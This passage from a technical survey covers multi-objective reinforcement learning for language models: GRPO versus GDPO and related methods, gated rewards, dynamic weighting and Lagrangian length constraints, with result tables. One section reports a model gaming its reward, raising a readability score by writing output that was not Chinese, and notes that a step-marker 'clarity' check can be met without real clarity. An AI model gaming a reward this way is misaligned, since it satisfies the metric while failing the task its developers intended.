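Ichihara and colleagues treat a high-variance reward as a danger because it can dominate the others, while Jiang and colleagues treat high variance as a sign that there is something to learn. Either can be right, depending on where the variance comes from. In a test by Ichihara and colleagues, a small network chose among 50 options, and three rewards measured the same underlying value with noise of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO followed the noisiest reward and learned slowly or not at all from the others, while MO-GRPO improved on all three. But when half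 the answers in a group pass a correctness check, the variance reflects the difference between correct and incorrect answers, which is the information training needs. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may give too much weight to a badly designed reward whose variance is mostly noise.

### Dropping answers or dividing them into blocks

Separate advantages can still cancel when a program adds them up. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD$^2$PO*, deal with this by leaving out rollouts on which the rewards disagree. Their stricter rule drops any rollout that has a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another. The softer rule computes

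$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_kA_k\right|}{\sum_k\left|w_kA_k\right|}$$

and keeps the rollout if the result exceeds a threshold, which was 0.8 in most of their experiments. The value is 1 when all the advantages have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. The program then multiplies the prompt's whole update by the share of rollouts that it kept.

In the group of 16, both rules drop the seven short wrong answers, which is probably what a developer would want. They also drop one of the group's two correct answers, the one that is too long. On tool calling with rewards for correctness and length, training with the stricter rule made each of three models 1.3 to 1.7 points more accurate than the better of GRPO and GDPO did. These are averages of five runs, but the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 1.0 to 6.4 points, so the gains are suggestive at best.

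If each reward concerns a different part of the text, the rewards need not be added together. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) applies each objective's advantage only to the tokens in its own block. For example, if a model solves a maths problem in one block and states its confidence in the next, a badly judged confidence does not count against the solution.

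The later block's reward can depend on what came before, so to keep the comparison fair, Pavlenko and colleagues compare it only with rollouts in the same group that had the same intermediate outcome, such as a correct solution. This avoids sampling many continuations of every solution. On maths tasks with confidence estimates, the method reduced interference and was competitive with a leading approach that uses a specially designed reward. It suits tags and structured output better than length, which is a property of the whole answer.

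### Results in favour of separate standardisation

In the clearest demonstration, Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate from English into Chinese with two rewards. BLEURT, a neural metric, measured how close the translation was to a reference, and TRank measured how easy it was to read. The model trained with GRPO raised its readability score by not writing Chinese. They then repeated the experiment with a large penalty for output that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with those of the untrained model.

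| Method | Not in Chinese | Judge's preference rate | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Judge's preference rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

The effective-weight formula predicts this failure. In the English to Japanese training runs that Ichihara and colleagues plotted, readability always varied more than BLEURT, and GRPO again improved readability at the expense of BLEURT. Leaving out the standard deviation did not help with Chinese, as expected, because it does not change the ratio between the rewards. Once the developer had closed the loophole with a penalty, GRPO came within 2.5 points of MO-GRPO, so most of MO-GRPO's advantage came from resisting a flaw in one of the rewards.

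Equal influence has a drawback when rewards conflict. In a test on general instructions, one reward model gave higher scores to long answers, while another reward was higher for answers close to the length of a reference answer. MO-GRPO left both scores almost where they had started (5.55 to 5.51 and 0.42 to 0.44 for Qwen). Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the starting model as the right behaviour here, but it also means that training achieved very little.

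Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four rollouts per prompt. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and measured how closely the names, parameters and values in each tool call matched a reference. The format reward was 0 or 1. The figures below are averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

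| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The 0% probably has to do with the rewards' ranges. If only one answer in a group of four has the right format and the answers otherwise score the same, its advantage is +1.73 when divided by the group's standard deviation and +0.75 when not. In a group split evenly between the best and worst correctness scores, skipping the division raises the advantages from ±1 to ±3. Across the batch, skipping it therefore makes the format signal about seven times weaker relative to correctness.

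Leaving out the division by the standard deviation can work well with a single reward. In *AlphaBet* (2026), a model learned to forecast events from a score that favours honest probabilities. Dividing by the standard deviation made the forecasts steadily worse, mainly because the probabilities became too extreme, while the share of correct top choices hardly changed. The experiment had only one reward, so it could not test whether a second reward would be lost without the division.

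For maths, Liu and colleagues gave equal weight to correctness and the 4,000-token limit. The next table averages their results over five benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Too long: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7% | 51.8% | 55.0% | 63.1% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 54.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% | 33.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

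GDPO kept to the limit more often than GRPO in every comparison, but it was much more accurate only on the smallest model. On that model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 of the 500 steps, and its longest answers became much longer. Liu and colleagues repeated the tool-calling runs five times but do not report repeats for maths, so it is hard to know how often GRPO would fail in this way.

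They also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write code, rewarding it for the share of tests passed and, if every test passed, for staying within the limit. A second pair of runs added a reward for code that runs without errors. Averages over four benchmarks were as follows.

| Rewards | Method | Tests passed | Too long | Code with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | GRPO | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| Two | GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
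| Three | GRPO | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Three | GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

GDPO passed more tests when there were two rewards, but it lost that lead when there were three and did better on length and errors. We should expect this if the rewards have equal influence, because correctness then has a third of the influence rather than half.

### Results against it

Other teams have had much less success with GDPO. Jiang and colleagues tested it on maths with two Qwen3 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They used 16 rollouts per prompt and 500 steps, and gave equal weight to the rewards for correctness and for staying within a 4,000-token limit. They also tested GDPO without its third step, batch normalisation, a version that amounts to MO-GRPO.

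| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base: accuracy | Within limit | Qwen3-8B-Base: accuracy | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 39.9% | 77.8% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| GRPO on the sum | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| GDPO without batch normalisation | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

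GDPO ended with about half the accuracy of the untrained models. DVAO beat the plain sum by 3.2 points on the smaller model and 1.2 on the larger, even though the two methods differ only in how much each prompt counts. This weighting could explain the gains, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how much results vary across training runs, and gains of this size could also be chance.

*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) used GDPO as a baseline for a method that learns from Pareto comparisons. The team treated each test as a separate reward on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. The table shows these results alongside those of the other teams. For this paper, the sum is the pass-rate reward and the score is joint success.

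| Source | Task | Model | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling, two rewards | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Tool calling, two rewards | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| | | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1% | 55.4% |
| | Tool calling, three rewards | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.8% | 55.3% |
| | | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% | 60.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Maths, two rewards | Qwen3-4B-Base | 39.0% | 13.4% |
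| Yamashita and colleagues | MBPP | Qwen3-0.6B | 42.5% | 36.5% |
| | | Qwen3-4B | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| | Maths with extra instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 30.7% | 23.3% |

On two sets of prompts with several instructions each, Yamashita and colleagues found that the two methods scored within about half a point of each other. *What Broke & Why* reports four failed attempts from its training logs. The first normalised five rewards separately and diluted the correctness signal, and none of the four beat a single gated reward. However, one of them ran out of memory, so its failure is not evidence against the idea itself.

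### Why the results disagree

Chance explains some of the smaller differences. In the five-run tool-calling tests by Liu, Liu and colleagues, GDPO's accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B with two rewards had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so its 0.6-point deficit there could easily be chance. The six-point gap on MBPP is unlikely to be, since the standard deviations over three runs were 0.6 for GRPO and 1.4 for GDPO. Chance is also unlikely to explain a collapse on both of the models that Jiang and colleagues trained for maths.

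The base models may have made GDPO's task harder. More than 90% of their answers were within the length limit before training, so a typical group contained only one or two that were too long, and standardising each reward separately penalises such rare failures heavily. In the maths experiments by Liu and colleagues, between a third and two thirds of answers were too long at the start. But this heavy penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because GDPO without batch normalisation also applies it and did about as well as the plain sum on the same models.

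That comparison points to batch normalisation. The advantages in each group already average zero, so this third step should only multiply every advantage in the batch by one number. That number grows when many groups have identical rewards and so give no signal. If four groups in five are like this, their zero advantages shrink the batch's standard deviation, making the remaining advantages 2.2 times as large. Liu and colleagues filtered out groups with identical total rewards in their maths runs. Jiang and colleagues do not list such a filter, but they used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its steps to the size of recent gradients and so cancels much of any lasting change in scale. Larger advantages alone therefore seem too weak to explain a loss of 25 points.

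Computing the batch's mean and standard deviation over tokens instead of rollouts, as Yamashita and colleagues did, could do more damage because it gives long answers more weight. Suppose that a batch has two groups of two answers. In the first, a 1,000-token answer has an advantage of +1 and a 5,000-token answer has −1. In the second, two 3,000-token answers failed in the same way and both have an advantage of zero. The average over tokens is −0.33. Subtracting it and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.62 turns each zero into +0.53, so training would reinforce two failed answers. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether they averaged over tokens or rollouts, so this remains a guess, but anyone using GDPO can check for it in a few minutes.

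Yamashita and colleagues also tested REINFORCE++, which normalises the total reward over all the tokens in a batch. On Qwen3-0.6B with the pass-rate reward, it scored 38.5%, between GDPO and GRPO, which is consistent with normalising over the batch causing some of the harm. On Qwen3-4B, however, REINFORCE++ scored below GRPO, while GDPO did not. REINFORCE++ also does not subtract the group's mean, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of normalising over the batch.

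Other results contradict this explanation. Liu and colleagues found that runs without batch normalisation occasionally failed to converge. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool calling and got 60.1% accuracy with full GDPO but only 44.3% without batch normalisation, which is below the untrained model's 47.8%. Each version has therefore failed in a setting where the other did not.

Tuning is a less likely explanation for GDPO's results. Yamashita and colleagues chose the learning rates for GDPO and GRPO in the same way, from five options each. They compared these options on only 75 MBPP problems, so the rate they chose for GDPO may not have been the best. Jiang and colleagues gave all methods the same learning rate. They also tried five weightings on Qwen3-4B-Base, and GDPO's results varied erratically between them, which suggests instability more than a badly chosen weight.

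How much GDPO helps probably also depends on the kind of reward. Its wins in tool calling came when the rewards had very different ranges or when there were three of them. When Jiang and colleagues put both tool-calling rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, GDPO was still about 1.7 points more accurate than the plain sum on two models, but its format compliance was 5.4 points higher on one and 8.3 points lower on the other. On MBPP, the three tests all measure whether the same program is correct, so there was no difference in scale to correct, and GDPO could only give more weight to whichever test split the group least evenly. Developers whose rewards are already on the same scale have less to gain from standardising them separately. Before changing the algorithm, they can log each reward's standard deviation within the groups to see how unequal the rewards' influence is.

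## Why do easy objectives win first, and how can a harder one be given priority?

When training uses several rewards, one usually rises first, and it may not be the one the developer cares about most. Liu and colleagues saw this when they trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B with equal weights on correctness and the 4,000-token limit. Under both GRPO and GDPO, which standardises each reward separately, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 of the 500 steps. The correctness reward fell over the same period and then recovered, more strongly under GDPO. Under GRPO, the late decline described earlier began after about 400 steps, although the average length reward was still almost perfect.

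### Why some rewards rise first

Training can only teach a requirement if some rollouts in a group meet it and others miss it. If the policy meets a requirement with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains both outcomes with probability

$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

A group of 16 rollouts has an almost 100% chance of containing both passes and failures when the pass rate is 50%, but only a 28% chance when it is 2%. An easy requirement therefore gives a signal on nearly every prompt from the first step, while a hard one does so only occasionally. The hard requirement's signal also carries less weight, because a reward that varies less within a group has less influence under GRPO.

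Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following*, saw this pattern when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with up to five checkable instructions, with a reward of one point for each instruction met. The model reliably got better at following instructions it already followed well. It improved unevenly on harder ones, and hardly improved on some that it had almost never followed.

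However, chance successes cannot fully explain the maths runs. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved 52% of the benchmark problems but kept only 37% of its answers within the length limit, so it met the "easy" requirement less often. The limit was probably easier to learn because writing less satisfies it on every prompt, whereas different maths problems need different skills.

On other tasks, correctness improves before format. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. The format reward stayed near zero until correctness levelled off after 25–30 steps. This fits the explanation that models first learn what they already get right by chance, because the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model used the right format only 4.7% of the time in tests by Liu and colleagues. The correctness reward also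 gave partial credit, and its range was six times as wide as the format reward's. A short trial run is worth doing before choosing a remedy, because it will show which reward rises first in a given set-up.

For the same average success rate, uneven progress leaves fewer answers that meet every requirement. If a policy meets two independent requirements 90% and 50% of the time, 45% of its answers meet both. If it meets each 70% of the time, the average is the same but 49% of its answers meet both. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in answers pooled from 15 models. They drew many sets of answers that each met 68% of their instructions on average, and the more uneven sets had fewer answers that met every instruction.

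### Lowering the weight of the easy reward

The obvious remedy is to give the easy reward less weight. Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They then repeated the sweep with a gated length reward, which is given for a short answer only if it is also correct. These are the results on AIME, where the model scored 55.4% before training and 85.6% of its answers exceeded the length limit.

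| Method | Length weight | Accuracy | Over limit | Accuracy, gated | Over limit, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| | 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 55.5% | 38.3% |
| | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 56.5% | 43.8% |
| | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| GDPO | 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| | 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| | 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
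| | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Without the gate, reducing the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers were too long. Even at 0.25, at least 95% of answers were within the limit, and accuracy stayed below the untrained model's.

One likely reason easy objectives win first is that GRPO's normalisation scales even a small length reward up to full strength in groups where every answer is wrong. GDPO preserves the weight, but those groups still contain no correctness signal to counteract the length reward.

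### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

The gated length reward removes the signal from such groups:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } L\le 4000 \text{ and } r_{\text{correct}}=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the previous section's group of 16 answers, two were correct and eight were short, including one that was both. Under GRPO on the plain sum, each of the seven short wrong answers had an advantage of +0.63. With the gate, each gets −0.36, the same as the long wrong answers, while the short correct answer gets +3.44 and the long correct answer gets +1.54.

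Correctness fell much less early in training. On AIME at equal weights, the gate added 4.6 points to GDPO's accuracy and 3.1 to GRPO's, but it let more answers exceed the limit, especially under GRPO. Over five benchmarks, the gate added about 1.5 points to GDPO's accuracy and left GRPO's at 68.3%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO does not gain meaningful accuracy from the looser limit. Their sweep suggests this is true mainly when the weights are equal. With a length weight of 0.25, the gate raised GRPO's average accuracy from 68.8% to 70.6%, close to GDPO's 71.2%, although 20% of GRPO's answers were still too long, compared with 14% of GDPO's.

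They also write that weights behave more predictably once the gate is in place. This holds for GRPO on AIME, where each cut in the weight increased the share of overlong answers. But for GDPO, the first cut raised that share from 12% to 32%, and the next two barely changed it.

The drawbacks of gating are greatest where the policy is weakest. With GDPO and the gate at equal weights, 1.4% of answers were too long on MATH, where 94% were correct, compared with 12.3% on AIME. When almost no answers are correct, the gate removes nearly all guidance on the secondary requirement, because most groups earn no reward. Gating a format reward is especially risky early in training, because a verifier may be unable to read an answer until the format is right.

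A chain of smaller gates loses less of the signal. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, scored each tool call in three steps:

- 0.4 for the right tool
- 0.3 more if the argument names are also right
- a further 0.3 if the values are right as well

A call to the wrong tool gets no reward, even if its arguments happen to match. An additive reward would still give it credit for the arguments.

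On API-Bank, a test of tool use, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with this chain scored 72.2%, compared with 64.8% for an all-or-nothing reward and 65.3% for an additive one. All three runs used a curriculum that selected prompts of suitable difficulty. Without it, the scores were 66.7%, 60.5% and 64.3% respectively, so the chain's lead over the additive reward fell from 6.9 points to 2.4. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates, because the chain also requires each step to match exactly, while the additive reward gives credit for partial overlap.

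Another way to recover signal from failed answers is to rewrite their instructions so that the answers satisfy them. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) does this for selected failures while keeping the all-or-nothing reward. For example, an answer that met two of three instructions could become a success for a prompt with just those two. Training then uses both the original and the rewritten examples.

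### Weights that change during training

A fixed weight cannot follow a reward that is informative at step 20 and nearly full at step 100. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues tried two ways of adjusting rewards as training proceeds. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with three rewards of 0 or 1:

- **Accuracy:** the answer exactly matches the reference.
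- **Conciseness:** the program compares the response's length with the average of earlier rollouts.
- **Clarity:** the response contains explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second".

The clarity check is easy to satisfy without being clear, so high scores on it say little about how readable the answers are.

Their hypervolume-guided method leaves the developer's weights alone. After each step, the program tests the policy on validation problems and calculates ΔHV, the hypervolume that the result adds to the best results so far. It then multiplies every reward in the next batch by

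$$0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta \text{HV})$$

The factor is 0.5 if the last step added nothing and 0.65 if it added 0.1. All the objectives share this factor, so the method cannot move priority from an easy objective to a hard one. The factor works more like a learning rate that rises after a successful step. Under GRPO it should have almost no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it.

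The gradient-based method does change the weights. It needs a separate gradient ∇Jᵢ for each objective and updates the weights by

$$w_i\leftarrow\frac{w_i\,e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\eta I_k/\mu}},\qquad I_i=\nabla J_i\cdot\sum_k\nabla J_k$$

where η and μ control the speed of the change. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in the same direction as the others. Suppose there are only two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 1) for clarity and (−1, 1) for conciseness. They add up to (2, 2), so the values of I are 4, 4 and 0. With equal starting weights and η/μ = 0.1, the new weights are 37%, 37% and 25%.

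Similarly, during training the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy. But the rule would not help an objective that the policy almost never achieves, because that objective's gradient is close to zero and so it would lose weight too.

The table shows the GRPO results. Each figure is an average over a run's best checkpoints (those on its Pareto front). The accuracy-focused setting gives accuracy half the weight, and the efficiency-focused setting gives it a quarter.

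| Experiment | Weighting | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | Fixed, accuracy-focused | 83.2% | 701 | 96.2% |
| | Guided, accuracy-focused | 85.0% | 619 | 97.0% |
| | Fixed, efficiency-focused | 83.7% | 650 | 97.0% |
| | Guided, efficiency-focused | 84.0% | 731 | 96.7% |
| Gradient | Fixed, accuracy-focused | 83.6% | 831 | 94.8% |
| | Fixed, efficiency-focused | 83.5% | 842 | 95.0% |
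| | Gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |

In the gradient experiment, changing the weights shortened answers by more than a fifth at the same accuracy. However, fixed weights did just as well in the hypervolume experiment, which used a different learning-rate schedule and ordinary clipping. The training settings therefore mattered about as much as whether the weights were fixed or changing.

The hypervolume method improved all three scores in four of nine comparisons across GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Two of those four used REINFORCE, whose runs varied widely even with identical settings. Lu, Wang and colleagues say they therefore ran each REINFORCE configuration three times and reported the run that converged fastest. They did the same for the baselines, so this does not obviously favour their method, but it hides how much the results vary. The accuracy gains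 in the two REINFORCE comparisons were only 1.2 and 1.6 points.

The gradient-based method improved accuracy most with REINFORCE, reaching 80.2% compared with 76.4% for the best fixed weights. With RLOO, it was one point less accurate than the best fixed weights but gave shorter answers. On Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shortening answers consistently reduced accuracy, and neither method helped much because no choice of weights can remove a real conflict between two objectives.

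Computing a gradient for each objective also takes extra time. The gradient-based method reached its best checkpoints in about six fewer steps on average, out of roughly 70, but each step took 2.6 to 2.9 times as long as an ordinary one when He, Bi and colleagues timed it with two rewards.

### Cheaper signals for changing the weights

SAW, the method that He, Bi and colleagues propose, needs only the mean and standard deviation of each reward in the batch. It makes each weight proportional to the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a reward of 0 or 1 that a share p of answers earns, this ratio is

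$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

SAW bases each requirement's weight on a value that is 0.23 when 95% of answers pass, 1 when half do and 4.4 when 5% do, so weight shifts away from requirements the policy already meets reliably. SAW added less than 3% to the time per step. On tool calling, it improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.0 points over the same algorithm with equal weights. Correctness levelled off first in those runs, so SAW sped up the learning of format. Because SAW gives more weight to whichever reward still varies, a developer who cares more about correctness has to add a fixed priority weight as well.

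Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the room left for improvement instead. Their method, SA-MRPO, starts from GDPO's separate advantages and changes the weight of each one to

$$w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}$$

where sₖ is how far the reward's average has risen from its minimum towards its maximum. If the length reward is 95% full and correctness is 40% full, γ = 0.75 gives correctness about six times the weight of length. Setting γ to zero gives GDPO.

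SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on maths with Qwen2.5 models. It had more overlong answers in 10, though never more than 1.7%. Each configuration was trained only once. Wang, Chen and colleagues also compared several methods on DeepSeek-R1-7B, with two or three runs each and a limit of 4,096 tokens at test time.

| Method | Average accuracy, four benchmarks | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
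| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

The length reward here was strict, falling to zero at 2,048 tokens, and most methods lost accuracy as they shortened their answers. SAW and SA-MRPO largely avoided this loss, but their answers were also much longer than those of the other methods that treat rewards separately, so part of their advantage may come from putting less pressure on length. Comparing them with GDPO at a smaller fixed length weight would test this. The difference between SAW and SA-MRPO is not much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about two points.

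SA-MRPO also treats any reward below its maximum as one that can still improve. If a verifier wrongly rejects a third of correct answers, the correctness reward cannot exceed about 67%, so it keeps a large weight even when the policy has nothing left to learn. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nominal and achievable improvement can differ, and they found the method sensitive to corrupted rewards.

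### Paying more for rare successes

Weights can also depend on what happens within a single group. For each instruction that an answer follows, Zhang and colleagues pay more if few of the other answers follow it. If nⱼ of the K answers in a group follow instruction j, following it is worth

$$1-\frac{n_j}{K}$$

An answer also earns a bonus for following two instructions that the policy rarely manages to combine. If mⱼₖ answers follow both j and k, the pair is worth

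$$1-\frac{m_{jk}}{\min(n_j,n_k)}$$

The total reward is the sum of the first kind of reward divided by the number of instructions, plus twice the average bonus over the pairs the answer satisfies.

Take a group of 16 in which 14 answers follow an easy instruction, two follow a hard one and one follows both.

| Instructions followed | Answers | One point each | Scarcity-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
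| Both | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Hard only | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Easy only | 13 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With one point per instruction, the group's mean is exactly 1, so the answer that follows only the hard instruction has an advantage of zero. The scarcity-aware mean is 0.17, which gives that answer a positive advantage and the 13 easy successes a negative advantage.

This cannot help if no answer in the group follows the hard instruction. Zhang and colleagues therefore began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They picked the types of instruction that the policy followed less than half the time and sampled up to 32 answers per prompt. Of the answers that followed the hard instruction, they kept those that also followed the most other instructions. When none did, they added a sentence telling the model to focus on the hard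 instruction first. This produced only 900 examples, and a larger set generally worked less well.

The table shows how often answers followed every instruction on IFBench, a test whose types of instruction did not appear in training.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 27.7% |
| One point per instruction | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning first, one point per instruction | 39.2% | 43.1% |
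| Fine-tuning first, scarcity-aware reward | 44.3% | 48.4% |

Each part added roughly four or five points on both models. But on the first turn of Multi-IF, a multilingual test, the larger model scored 1.5 points lower with the full method than with ordinary training. One category of instruction, which included requests to copy the text between two character positions, stayed at 0% under every method. The policy probably never carried out those requests correctly.

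Giving larger rewards for rare successes also gives larger rewards for the verifier's rare mistakes. If the verifier wrongly accepts one answer in 16, that answer would receive 94% of the maximum reward for that instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only with exact programs as verifiers, and they warn that model-based verifiers could introduce noise.

### Training in stages

Developers can also avoid competition between objectives by introducing them in stages. Kimi k1.5's developers switched on its length reward late for this reason. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that writes an answer, checks it and revises it. The first training stage rewards correct formatting, a correct first answer and an accurate check. Only the next stage trains revision, because a model cannot revise sensibly until it can detect whether its answer is wrong.

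*Ministral 3* (2026) put the harder-to-learn skills first, training on maths, code and visual reasoning before moving to general requests, with a model judge checking answers against lists of criteria. The later stage improved instruction following and kept or raised scores on science and maths. This is encouraging, since a later stage can easily erode skills learned in an earlier one, but the paper does not compare this order with training on everything at once.

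*MATCH* has better evidence for a related idea, staging the prompts by difficulty. Its curriculum estimates each prompt's difficulty from recent rewards, then selects prompts near the current average along with some of the hardest. Removing the curriculum lowered the API-Bank score by 5.5 points. But the initial estimates required about 512,000 sampled answers (128 for each of the 4,000 training prompts), while the training itself could use at most 240,000.

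Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning does not always help. *ToolRL* (2025) found that first fine-tuning on 400 examples raised rewards during training but lowered scores on a standard test of tool use, from 53.0% to 46.4% for a three-billion-parameter model and from 58.4% to 39.3% for a seven-billion-parameter model. It attributes the lower scores to the models memorising the examples. Zhang and colleagues may have avoided this problem because their examples were the policy's own answers, which required less change from the model.

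A schedule that changes a reward during training cannot fix a reward for the wrong behavior. When *ToolRL* added a reward for longer reasoning, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 46.2% to 33.2%. Accuracy fell further, to 28.5%, when the target length grew gradually during training.

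## Can a requirement be enforced as a constraint instead of a weighted reward?

To put a weight on brevity, a developer has to decide how much accuracy a shorter answer is worth. Few people can say, but many know how many tokens they can afford. They can therefore ask training for the most accurate policy whose answers average at most B tokens:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[L]\le B$$

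Here r is the correctness reward and L is the length of an answer.

### Letting training find the weight

The usual method turns the limit back into a penalty but leaves the size of the penalty to the training program. This adjustable weight is the multiplier λ, and the combined objective is called the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{B}-1\right),\qquad\lambda\ge0$$

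The program changes the policy to raise this quantity and changes the multiplier λ to lower it. If answers are too long on average, the bracket is positive and λ goes up. If they are within the budget, λ goes down until it reaches zero. The policy and λ stop changing when the average length equals the budget, or when it stays below the budget and λ is zero, in which case the limit no longer affects training.

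Researchers call this primal-dual training because the program alternates between updating the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier λ (the dual variable). It first holds λ fixed and improves the policy with GRPO on the penalised reward, then measures the average length and adjusts λ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. The policy is still training on a weighted sum at each step, but the developer has chosen the length limit rather than the weight.

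### One step of LACONIC

*LACONIC* adds this idea to GRPO. Each answer has a cost that is zero up to the budget and then grows with length, and the program subtracts λ times the cost from the correctness reward:

$$c=\max\left\{\frac{L-B}{B},\,0\right\},\qquad R=r-\lambda c$$

After updating the policy, it adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\min\left\{\Lambda,\ \max\left\{0,\ \lambda_{\text{old}}+\eta\,\frac{\bar L-B}{B}\right\}\right\}$$

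where L̄ is the average length in the batch, η is a step size and Λ is a ceiling.

Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens, generation stops at 4,000, and λ is currently 0.1. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens is 50% over the budget, so its reward is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A correct answer within the budget gets the full 1. If the batch averages 3,000 tokens, λ rises by half of η. With η = 0.01, the largest step size in the paper's experiments, λ goes from 0.1 to 0.105, and the same 3,000-token answer would get 0.9475 in the next batch. If the batch averaged 1,000 tokens instead, λ would fall to 0.095.

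The ceiling keeps brevity from outranking correctness. A wrong answer within the budget always earns zero. A correct answer of L tokens earns more than that only if

$$\lambda<\frac{B}{L-B}$$

For the longest possible answer, 4,000 tokens, the right-hand side is 2,000/2,000 = 1. As long as λ stays below 1, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one. If λ could reach 1.5, a correct 4,000-token answer would earn −0.5, and training would favour a short wrong answer over it. The drawback of capping λ is that the policy will miss any budget that requires a λ above the cap.

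*LEASH* (Li, Ma et al., 2025) uses a nearly identical method with a different safeguard. Correct answers start with a reward of +1 and wrong ones with −1. The method subtracts the length penalty, then raises any reward below −1 to −1. A wrong answer therefore loses nothing more for being long, and a correct one can never rank below it. Length matters only among correct answers, much as with the gated reward in the previous section.

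### Why a linear cost collapsed

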